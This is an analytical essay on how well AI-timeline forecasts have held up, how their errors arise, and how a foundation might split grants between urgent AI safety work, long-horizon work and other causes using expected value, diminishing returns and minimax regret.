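In an early assessment of AI forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed considerably, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The finding removes expert authority as a reason to trust a date, though a forecast of twenty years could still be right. It applies less strongly to recent forecasts based on measured trends, which hardly existed in 2012.

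Some of those recent forecasts can now be checked against events, and most of the errors were underestimates of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and domain experts an 8.6% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many other forecasts with events, including his own as a member of the institute's panel. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did but still underestimated it on two benchmarks, FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) and LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming).

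| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
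| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

When the panel's survey opened on 20 April, the record for software tasks was 1.5 hours. Most of the growth that the median expert expected by December occurred before the survey closed in May.

Mathematics was a bigger surprise. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Nobody has formally validated it yet, and Todd says that could take years. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

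A general bias towards late forecasts would be a reason to move every arrival date earlier, but these misses are much weaker evidence of one than the same number with separate causes would be. Todd blames much of his own error on doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. Anyone who made the same judgement would have been wrong about several benchmarks at once.

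Forecasters also did better on questions closer to the definition of transformative AI. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. An industrial revolution consists of such effects, so AI reaching a benchmark three years earlier than forecast does not mean transformative AI will also arrive three years early.

Other predictions have expected too much of AI too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site that grades prominent public predictions, had graded five by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. Those four included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was of the Olympiad gold medal that the tournament's forecasters had thought unlikely. Five predictions chosen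 for their prominence cannot establish an error rate, but they show that forecasters do not always underestimate AI.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions within a year. Its December 2025 model predicted an automated coder (AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, describes this as a delay of about four years, due partly to new allowances for shortages of power, data centres and chips. In February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in *AI 2027*, and it moved its AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

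Then the dates moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, as he estimated, this change in his judgement brings the date forward by about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months.

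In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) left the forecasts almost unchanged and conceded "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. Less than three months later, they and their colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, to arrive in 2027.

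The main cause of that last revision was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model in August had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%. If the estimate is right, either the August model was badly overconfident or something very unlikely happened. But METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a speed-up of 1.3 would be much weaker evidence against the August model.

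### Why arrival itself offers no test

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. We can check a weather forecaster's calibration by collecting all the days given a 30% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about 30% of them. Transformative AI arrives only once, so even if a thousand forecasters each give it a 30% chance of arriving before 2040, there will be only one outcome to compare their forecasts with.

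That outcome will be some evidence about who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives arrival before 2040 a probability of 60% and another gives 20%. If AI arrives before 2040, the odds in favour of the first forecaster's model triple, because 60 is three times 20. If it doesn't, those odds halve, because the first forecaster gave non-arrival 40% and the second gave it 80%. Someone who began with strong reasons to trust one model could still favour it after either result, and both results would come too late to guide the foundation's grants.

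The usual substitute is a good forecasting record on other questions. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, over periods from hours to years. Forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies across 12 domains, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Some of the best evidence on individual skill covers less than a year. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen in 300 days from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days.

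That is an impressive advantage, but 300 days is much shorter than the wait until 2040. Short-range forecasters can often assume that present institutions and trends will continue, whereas a transformative technology is important because it would break them. Forecasters also improve by learning quickly which predictions failed, and feedback on events decades away comes too late to help them.

AI forecasters have similar limits. They now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats how much their performance drops on other types of question as an open problem. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does. A funder who wants to know how much a grant will achieve if AI arrives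 in 2030 needs a conditional forecast.

A timeline model that accounts for investment, computing power and recent progress is better informed than a guess. But no track record shows that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, so a funder has to judge how its probabilities might be wrong.

### Four kinds of error

An invented forecast shows how much each kind of error can matter. Let $m$ be the median wait in years from the start of 2027, and suppose that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. This gives the shape most timeline forecasts share, with a peak in the near future and a long tail. The probability of arrival before 2040, which is 13 years away, is

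$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(13/m)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Take a median of 2047, so that $m = 20$, and an 80% interval from a third of that wait to three times it, or from 2033 to 2087. Then $\sigma$ is about 0.86 and $P$ is 31%.

| Forecast | Probability of arrival before 2040 |
|---|---|
| Starting forecast: median 2047, 80% interval 2033-2087 | 31% |
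| Centre moved to 2059 | 15% |
| Centre moved to 2042 | 43% |
| Spread narrowed to an 80% interval of 2040-2057 | 9% |
| Transformative AI comes five years after the forecast milestone | 14% |
| Transformative AI needs only two-thirds of the wait for that milestone | 49% |
| Panel median uncertain because of shared errors | 13-55% |

**The median may be wrong.** The dates 2059 and 2042 are the AI Impacts medians from 2022 and 2024, so two years of actual revisions would almost triple the probability. The direction of the next revision is unknown, because a forecast should already include any change the forecaster can predict. The AI Impacts median has moved earlier in all three revisions since 2016, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction one time in four.

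**A timeline forecast may be too narrow.** *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A funder who adopts one typical expert's curve therefore leaves out about half the variance, which makes the standard deviation about 30% too small. This is an average over many questions and may not hold for arrival dates. Ord similarly argues, in his essay for Forethought, that a narrow forecast implies equally informed people who disagree with it are very unlikely to be right, although they turn out to be right about half the time.

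Widening the spread pulls the probability of arrival before 2040 towards 50%, which raises it for people who expect late arrival and lowers it for people who expect early arrival. The narrow forecast in the table, with its median of 2047, gives 9%, and widening it raises this to 31%. With a median of 2032 and an equally narrow spread, the probability is more than 99%, and the same widening reduces it to 87%.

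**The forecast may be about the wrong milestone.** AI could match professionals at all computer-based work several years before it transformed civilisation, because factories, laws and habits take time to change. It could also transform civilisation before reaching that level, by automating scientific research first. A forecast of the wrong event could therefore be too early or too late. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of full automation of labour by 2037 and a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Neither is the event that matters to the foundation, so even a perfect forecast of either would need adjusting.

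**Forecasters who read each other may share an error.** Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger when surveys, prediction markets and computing models all move towards earlier dates. Their agreement would be full confirmation only if the methods were independent. The AI Futures Project bases its models largely on METR's measurements, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about the same measurements, and Metaculus users can read both. People who work for similar employers can also share assumptions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading laboratories.

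Suppose each forecaster's error has standard deviation $\tau$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ forecasts then has an error with standard deviation

$$\tau\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

Suppose 25 forecasters' median estimates of the wait average 20 years, and each forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of two. If their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by a factor of only 1.15, which puts the probability of arrival before 2040 between about 25% and 37%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 1.7 and the range is 13-55%, which a funder could use as a starting point for a credal set. The true figure could lie outside either range, because both are based on typical errors rather than the largest possible ones. Adding a thousand forecasters with the same correlation would barely narrow the wider range, but adding a few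 whose evidence and assumptions were independent could narrow it considerably.

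## Expected value: weighting each arrival date by its probability

Once the trustees agree on a probability of early arrival, expected value tells them what to fund. Call that probability $p$, so that late arrival has probability $1 - p$. The options' expected values are then:

$$A = 100p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 80p$$
$$B = 10p + 90(1-p) = 90 - 80p$$
$$C = 45p + 50(1-p) = 50 - 5p$$

### The threshold probability

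A and B are equally good when $20 + 80p = 90 - 80p$, which gives $p = 70/160 = 0.4375$. The rule picks A when $p$ is above this threshold and B when it is below.

| Probability of early arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 66 | 48.5 |
| 0.4375 | 55 | 55 | 47.8 |
| 0.6 | 68 | 42 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 84 | 26 | 46 |

C never has the highest expected value, because the better of A and B is always worth at least 55 and C is never worth more than 50. Between probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.53, C has the lowest expected value. Expected value measures only the average payoff, so C's steadiness across arrival dates does not improve its ranking.

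The threshold is B's lead over A if arrival is late (70), divided by the sum of that lead and A's lead over B if arrival is early (90). If a trustee thought A's early lead should be twice as large, perhaps because more lives depend on it, the threshold would fall to 70/250, or 0.28. Revising the estimate of what is at stake can therefore change the decision as much as revising the estimate of when AI will arrive.

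Cutting Ord's forecast at 2031 gives $p = 0.2$, which favors B, while cutting it at 2038 gives $p = 0.5$, which favors A. The foundation can avoid choosing a cut by using the whole forecast. If payoffs change linearly between 2030 and 2070, A's lead over B is $90 - 4t$, where $t$ is the number of years from 2030 to arrival. The choice then depends only on the average of $t$, counting arrivals before 2030 as 2030 and arrivals after 2070 as 2070. A is better if that average is below 22.5 years.

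The percentiles in Ord's essay for Forethought imply an average wait of roughly 16 to 19 years, depending on how one draws the curve between them. That is equivalent to a $p$ between 0.52 and 0.59, so A has the higher expected value. Using only his median of 2038 would have given 0.8, because it leaves out the long tail of late dates.

### Constant and diminishing returns

If the good done is proportional to the money spent, the rule gives the whole budget to either A or B, except at the threshold, where every split is equally good. Whenever A has the higher expected value, moving another million from B to A raises the total, until B has nothing left. Revising $p$ from 0.43 to 0.45 would therefore move all 100 million dollars from B to A. Choosing the option with the lower expected value loses little when $p$ is this close to the threshold. At 0.45, A is worth 56 and B 54.

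Advice to donors often follows the same logic. *Philanthropic diversification*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Landsburg (1997) with arguing that if a donor's first dollar does the most good at one charity, the second dollar should go there too. Most people find this uncomfortable because they diversify their savings. Tomasik (2013) replies that diversifying savings makes sense because a person's first dollars pay for food and shelter and the last ones for luxuries, whereas a large charity that can keep expanding does about as much good with each donation as with the one before. He recommends spreading donations among small, new charities because they soon run out of good uses for money.

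A hundred million dollars may well be enough to meet that limit. Suppose the good an option does grows with the square root of spending, so that half the budget buys 71% of the full payoff. If a share $x$ goes to A and the rest to B, the expected value is

$$(20 + 80p)\sqrt{x} + (90 - 80p)\sqrt{1-x}.$$

This is highest when the last dollar does equal good in both places, which requires

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{20+80p}{90-80p}\right)^2.$$

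At $p = 0.6$ the ratio is $(68/42)^2$, or about 2.6, and A's share is 72%. At $p = 0.3$ it is $(44/66)^2$, or about 0.44, and A's share is 31%. Revising $p$ from 0.43 to 0.45 now moves A's share only from 49% to 52%.

A funder can accept these splits without being averse to risk or regret. At $p = 0.6$, a funder who cares only about expected value should prefer the split, which has an expected value of 79.9, compared with 68 for giving everything to A.

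C also gets money if its returns follow the same curve. The best shares are then proportional to the squares of the three expected values:

| Probability of early arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53.8% | 20.5% | 25.7% |
| 0.3 | 22.4% | 50.4% | 27.2% |

So an option that is never the best home for the whole budget can still deserve a quarter of it. The square root does exaggerate this, because the first dollar spent on anything has an extremely high return. Even if early arrival were certain, a split between A and B would leave B with 1%. Other curves give very different answers. For a division between A and B alone:

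| How the good done grows with spending | Effect of doubling the money | A's share at $p = 0.6$ | A's share at $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending to the power 0.9 | 87% more good | 99% | 2% |
| Spending to the power 0.75 | 68% more good | 87% | 16% |
| Square root | 41% more good | 72% | 31% |
| Logarithm | Adds the same amount each time | 62% | 40% |

A commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance* doubts, on empirical and theoretical grounds, that returns to philanthropy fall faster than logarithmically. If the commenter is right about A and B, diminishing returns cannot justify a more even split than the one in the last row.

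How steeply returns fall also depends on how much other funders spend. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* argues that what matters is how quickly the quality of giving declines across a whole cause, and The Ethical Economist notes that few donors other than billionaires give enough to affect that. Suppose other funders already spend 900 million dollars on each of the three kinds of work, and returns follow the square root of everyone's combined spending. The foundation's 100 million can then raise spending on a cause from 900 million to 1,000 million, a range where the curve is nearly straight. The rule again funds a single option unless $p$ is between about 0.42 and 0.46. The foundation therefore needs to know how much others are spending, as well as how likely early arrival is, before it decides how widely to spread its grants.

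### Spreading money out of caution

A funder can also split the budget because very bad results matter more than very good ones. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, describes an invented disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who does not get the right treatment. Treatment *a* is right with probability 0.3 and treatment *b* with probability 0.7, and nobody can have both. A planner who maximises the expected number of survivors gives everyone *b* and accepts a 30% chance that humanity dies out. A planner who instead maximises the expected logarithm of the survival rate gives *b* to 70% of people and *a* to 30%.

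Returns in this example are constant, since each dose of the right treatment saves one person no matter how many people have already had it. The planner splits the treatments because of how they value the total number of people saved. Manski writes that in such a case he would probably choose a valuation that treats the loss of everyone as infinitely bad.

If the foundation had constant returns but valued the logarithm of the total good it did, it would give A 73% at $p = 0.6$ and 31% at $p = 0.3$. These shares are almost identical to those under square-root returns, but C would receive nothing, because an even split between A and B does more good than C at both dates. Trustees who agree on how to split money between A and B may therefore disagree about C if some are splitting it out of caution and others because of diminishing returns.

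### Leverage-weighted probability

Some writers on AI strategy argue that a planner should give extra weight to the dates at which work would matter most. *Timelines to what?*, a post in the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's newsletter Multiplier, proposes a "decision importance, adjusted for leverage" distribution. This distribution covers when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out, rather than when AI will reach some level of capability. Those decisions may come before or after AI reaches that level.

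The post takes its estimates from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He estimates a roughly 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028, but assigns only 15% of decision importance to the period before 2029. The post then multiplies each period's importance by the leverage of work aimed at that period, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

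| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029-2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033-2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The weights are not probabilities of arrival, so a funder who read the 44% as the chance of transformative AI before 2029 would be badly misled.

The post's example is a person considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 that would make each later year of work 40% more effective, with the benefit ending after 2036. Starting work at once covers periods with 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance. Taking the degree means losing the first 15 points but multiplying the other 45 by 1.4, for a total of 63, which is slightly better. When leverage is included, starting at once is worth 90 and the degree is still worth 63.

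The post got its multipliers by "crudely repurposing" answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and it admits that they could be completely wrong. Starting at once is still better with a multiplier below 3, as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. But if Forethought is right that funders may achieve more on medium timelines, the true figure for a funder could be below 1.2, and the same reasoning would then favour investing first.

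Apart from neglect, the post's main reason for expecting high leverage on short timelines is that planners know more about which companies, techniques and governments will be involved. Cotton-Barratt had already made the neglect argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), when early arrival seemed much less likely. He suggested that people might be investing too little in preparing for early arrival, because if AI came soon there would be no later chance to prepare. That argument weakens as more funders act on it.

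Which dates to concentrate on can depend on how likely catastrophe seems. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should expect most of the remaining danger to come from unusually early arrival, and so should concentrate on early dates. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely might concentrate on late dates, where success is still a realistic possibility.

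Both conclusions are possible under the logistic curve, a common model of success, where a small effort raises the chance of success $s$ in proportion to $s(1-s)$. This product is highest when $s$ is 50%. If the chance of success is 50% under early arrival and 90% under late, the same small effort raises it 2.8 times as much in the early case. If the chances are 2% and 30%, the effort raises it almost 11 times as much in the late case.

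Delaney thinks the reasons for favouring early dates are slightly stronger and tentatively suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which is about 2033 on Ord's curve. He acknowledges that this is very simplistic and that in theory a planner should weigh every date. The shortcut would serve the foundation poorly, because planning for 2033 alone would ignore the half of Ord's probability that falls after 2038.

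The foundation should also avoid counting leverage twice. Its payoff table already has A achieving five times as much under early arrival as under late. Suppose $p$ is 0.3, and a trustee triples the weight on early arrival because safety work has more leverage then. The weights become 0.9 and 0.7, which rescale to 0.56 and 0.44, and the rule switches from B to A. This adjustment counts A's leverage a second time, and it also triples the weight of the early case for B and C, for which nobody has claimed any special leverage. Leverage-weighted probabilities are suitable for comparing projects whose impact rises and falls together, such as two careers in AI policy, but a comparison between causes should include leverage in the payoffs instead.

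### Long-horizon work and hedging

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early arrival because society is least prepared for it. By hedging, he means putting somewhat more into short timelines than their probabilities alone would justify. This is compatible with expected value, because poor preparation suggests that an extra dollar would achieve more.

Ord doubts that people who already work on AI risk need the same advice. He thinks they are hedging strongly and may even have started betting on early arrival. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he accepts that the risk of being overtaken by AI could remove between a fifth and a half of the expected value of a five-year project, but he thinks this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill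 founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that the organisation has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

His argument amounts to a simple test. Let $m$ be how many times as much good the long project does as the quick one if there is time to finish it, and let $q$ be the chance that AI arrives first. Ord accepts that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, so let $n$ be the extra value this gives to quick work in those fields. The long project is better if

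$$m(1-q) > n.$$

With no adjustment for neglect ($n = 1$), $m$ must be above 1.25 if the chance of being too late is 20%, and above 2 if it is 50%. If neglect triples the value of quick work, these thresholds rise to 3.75 and 6. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

The weak point is the estimate of $m$. Giving What We Can is an example because it succeeded, but a funder choosing among new organisations should include the failures in the average. If one in ten new organisations does 30 times as much good as the quick project and the rest do none, $m$ is only 3. This value passes the test without an adjustment for neglect but fails it if neglect triples the value of quick work.

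Ord's critics reply that work aimed at short timelines remains useful if AI arrives late, whereas work aimed at long timelines is often useless if AI arrives early. The foundation's table already assumes a large asymmetry in the other direction for A, which keeps only 20 of its 100 units of good under late arrival. If that entry is $a$ instead of 20, the threshold probability becomes

$$\frac{90 - a}{180 - a}.$$

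Raising $a$ to 40 lowers the threshold from 0.44 to 0.36, and raising $a$ to 60 lowers it to 0.25. A trustee who thought early arrival fairly unlikely could then favour A. Delaney adds that switching from a short-timeline plan to a long-timeline one is easier than the reverse, because late arrival leaves time to change course. He makes an exception for projects such as building a community, which nobody can rush at the end.

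How long urgent work stays useful probably depends on its type. A method for detecting deception in AI systems could still be useful decades later if the systems resemble today's. Political work is more likely to lose its value. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading companies, the core techniques and the American government may all have changed, and that if years pass without a transformation, people may dismiss those who warned of one. Campaigns that relied on a near date could then do harm, which would lower A's late payoff.

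Ord wants people to specialise so that somebody covers each plausible period, without every individual having to prepare for every date. He worries that everyone will make the same bet. Manski's example has a similar problem, because patients who choose for themselves all take treatment *b*. Funders who share a forecast and assume constant returns will all fund A at $p = 0.6$, even after A has more money than it can use well. They can avoid this by checking each other's grants and accounting for the diminishing returns to their combined spending.

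### When the probability itself is in doubt

Suppose the trustees have two forecasts that they cannot choose between, one giving early arrival a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.3. Expected value tells them to average. If $r$ is the probability that the first forecast is the right one to use, then

$$p = 0.6r + 0.3(1-r) = 0.3 + 0.3r.$$

This exceeds 0.4375 when $r$ is above 0.458, so A wins if the first forecast has more than about a 46% chance of being right. With equal weights, $p$ is 0.45 and A wins by 56 to 54. The disagreement affects the choice only through the weighted average $p$, because each option's expected value is linear in $p$. Equally weighted forecasts of 0.44 and 0.46 therefore lead to the same choice as equally weighted forecasts of 0.1 and 0.8.

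When combining forecasts, the trustees should average their probabilities, not their dates. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) combines a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a longer one with a median of 2039. The midpoint of those medians is 2033, but an equal mixture of the two forecasts has a median of 2030, with a quarter of its probability after 2041.

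Cook then calculated the best spending plan for a funder of AI safety work under different mixtures. Changing the weight on the short forecast by less than ten percentage points brought little or no improvement, while going from near certainty in the wrong forecast to near certainty in the right one improved the result by roughly 20-40%. The inputs are Cook's guesses, and the post is inconsistent about which mistake is worse. The general pattern is still plausible, because a plan close to the best one usually does almost as well.

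However, $r$ is also a guess, and giving the first forecast a 40% chance leads to the opposite grant from giving it a 60% chance. The trustees could put probabilities on the values of $r$ as well. If $r$ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the average is 0.5 and they should fund A. But these new probabilities are no better founded than the old ones, and adding more layers will always produce a single number without making it more reliable.

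Equal weighting is not neutral either, because the result depends on how the forecasts are counted. Equal weights on 0.6 and 0.3 favour A. Suppose the research group behind the second forecast later replaced it with two versions of its model, giving 0.28 and 0.32. Equal weights on all three forecasts now make $p$ equal to 0.4, and the rule switches to B, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. To prevent this, the trustees would have to judge which forecasts are independent, and that judgement is as uncertain as the one they were trying to avoid.

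The objection has less force when the answer does not depend on the exact weight. Trustees who are confident that $r$ lies between 0.5 and 0.8 should fund A whatever its exact value. Diminishing returns also make precision less important. If $r$ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, constant returns could justify giving A everything or nothing, but with square-root returns A's share when splitting with B stays between 39% and 65%.

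Defenders of expected value also argue that nobody can avoid choosing a weight. In their view, a foundation that gives everything to A acts as though $r$ were above 0.46, so it might as well say so and let others examine the figure. Writing the number down does make the disagreement easier to discuss. But the argument assumes that the foundation is maximising expected value. Trustees could choose A by a rule that uses no probabilities, and make the same grant without holding any view about $r$.

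## Minimax regret: limiting the worst mistake

Trustees who cannot agree on a probability of early arrival may still agree on how large a loss each mistake would cause. To apply minimax regret, they need only these losses, called regrets, and they choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

### The regret table

If transformative AI arrives early, A is the best option, worth 100, so funding B (worth 10) has a regret of 90 and funding C (worth 45) has a regret of 55. If it arrives late, B is the best option, worth 90, and the regrets are 70 for A and 40 for C.

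| Whole budget spent on | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgent AI safety work | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| B: long-horizon programme | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| C: quick-payoff work outside AI | 55 | 40 | 55 |

If the foundation has to give everything to one kind of work, minimax regret selects C, because C would be a moderate mistake at either date, while A and B would each be a serious mistake at one. Maximizing expected value never selects C, whatever the probability of early arrival. But C is the only option that is sure to be a mistake, since something else would have been better whenever AI arrived. Trustees who want a chance of having been right will find that hard to accept.

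### Splitting the budget between A and B

Suppose the foundation can divide its money and that half the money does half the good. Let $x$ be A's share, with the rest going to B. Regret is then $90(1-x)$ if arrival is early and $70x$ if it is late. Giving A more lowers the early regret and raises the late one, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

$$90(1-x) = 70x, \quad \text{so } x = \frac{90}{90+70} = 0.5625.$$

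A receives 56.25 million dollars and B receives 43.75 million. The regret is 39.4 whether arrival is early or late, well below C's 55. C gets nothing because the split yields more than C in both cases, with 60.6 if arrival is early and 50.6 if it is late.

A's share under minimax regret is one minus 0.4375, the probability of early arrival at which A and B have equal expected value. At that probability, $p$, the expected loss from missing an early arrival, $90p$, equals the expected loss from missing a late one, $70(1-p)$. Replacing $p$ with $1-x$, where $x$ is A's share, gives the equation for the split. A larger loss from missing an early arrival therefore lowers the probability at which A becomes the better bet and raises A's share under minimax regret.

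The share is not a forecast, though it is easy to misread as one. A trustee who thought early arrival had a probability of 0.5625, and who maximised expected value with constant returns, would give A the whole budget.

The minimax regret allocation also depends on the shape of the returns. With square-root returns, the best allocation for each date is a mixture, and regret is the shortfall from that mixture. Minimax regret then gives about 42% to A, 31% to B and 27% to C, with a largest regret of about 16. If returns were increasing instead, so that doubling the money quadrupled the good, as might happen with a field that needs critical mass, the best split between A and B would have a largest regret of 66, and the rule would go back to funding C alone.

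### How maximin differs

Maximin compares worst payoffs, which are 20 for A, 10 for B and 45 for C, so without splitting it also selects C. With splitting, it raises the worse of the two payoffs until they are equal:

$$10 + 90x = 90 - 70x, \quad \text{so } x = 0.5.$$

An even split yields 55 at both dates. The forum post *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* gives a general argument for dividing donations evenly, based on work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal on investment. If the models behind the options are all very doubtful, and about equally so, an even split comes close to maximising the lowest expected value. The foundation's figure is 50% only because the payoffs of A and B happen to change by the same amount, 80, between the two dates.

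The two rules can respond in opposite ways when a payoff rises. Suppose A were worth 120 under early arrival instead of 100. Minimax regret would increase A's share from 56% to 61%, because underfunding A would now forfeit more. Maximin would reduce it from 50% to 44%, because less money in A would be enough to make the early payoff equal the late one. A funder who thinks an option should get more money when its payoff rises will prefer the first response.

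Minimax regret is also unaffected by losses that the foundation cannot change. Lowering every early payoff by 1,000 for extinction risk switched maximin's choice to A, but it does not change any regret, so A still gets 56.25% under minimax regret.

### Why ambiguity alone leads to a split

The economist Charles Manski proved that minimax regret divides the money between two options whenever neither dominates the other, even with constant returns.

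If the whole budget goes to A, the largest regret is 70, all of it from late arrival. Moving one million dollars to B lowers the largest regret to 69.3, since the move creates an early regret of only 0.9. Likewise, if the whole budget goes to B, moving a little to A lowers the largest regret. Such a move fails to help only when the first option has no regret to reduce, meaning that it is at least as good as the other in every state. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) states that, for medical treatments with missing data, the rule gives everyone the same treatment if and only if that treatment dominates.

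Manski usually considers a planner who knows less than the foundation does. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the planner has only a lower and an upper limit for each of two treatments, and any combination within those limits could be true. Suppose the trustees knew that A was worth between 20 and 100 and B between 10 and 90, but had no idea how the two were connected. B's share under Manski's formula would be

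$$\frac{90-20}{(90-20)+(100-10)} = 43.75\%,$$

the same as before. The combinations that produce the most regret are a high A with a low B and a low A with a high B, and those are the foundation's two arrival dates.

Maximin's allocation does change. A and B could now both be at their lowest, where A is worth 20 and B only 10. Every dollar given to B then makes the worst case worse, so maximin gives everything to A. This is why Manski reports that maximin does not diversify in his setting. Maximin splits the foundation's budget only because A and B do badly at different dates.

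Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives a school example. Pupils who follow a district's existing curriculum complete 2.7 of the four years of high school on average. Nobody knows how they would do with an added summer programme, so the average could be anything from 0 to 4 years. Withholding the programme could mean up to 1.3 fewer years of schooling per pupil, and providing it could mean up to 2.7 fewer, so the minimax-regret rule assigns it to $1.3/4$, or 32.5%, of pupils. An adaptive version recalculates the share as results come in.

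Manski criticises the common practice of keeping the existing policy until strong evidence favours the new one, because he sees no intrinsic reason to treat one kind of error as worse than the other. A foundation that keeps its money in B until somebody proves that AI will arrive early follows the same practice. Trustees who do think one error is worse can give it more weight in the regret table. Counting early regret double, for example, would raise A's share to 72%.

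Diversification has a drawback, which is clearest in Manski's invented disease, x-pox. If the health agency has no probabilities, minimax regret gives each treatment to half the population, and half of the people are certain to die. Manski writes that one can reasonably argue for this or for giving everyone the same treatment. He also discusses the ethical objection that people in identical circumstances receive different treatment. This objection largely doesn't apply to the foundation, since it is dividing money among causes, but its split can never achieve more than 61, whereas A alone could achieve 100.

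When the money can't be divided, a lottery can replace a split. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, notes that random choice improves a planner's performance under minimax regret because the planner can set any probability for each action. Drawing lots with a 56.25% chance of A and a 43.75% chance of B would give the foundation an expected regret of 39.4 at either date. After the draw, the possible regret would be 70 for A or 90 for B, so the lottery protects the trustees only if they judge the procedure before they know its result.

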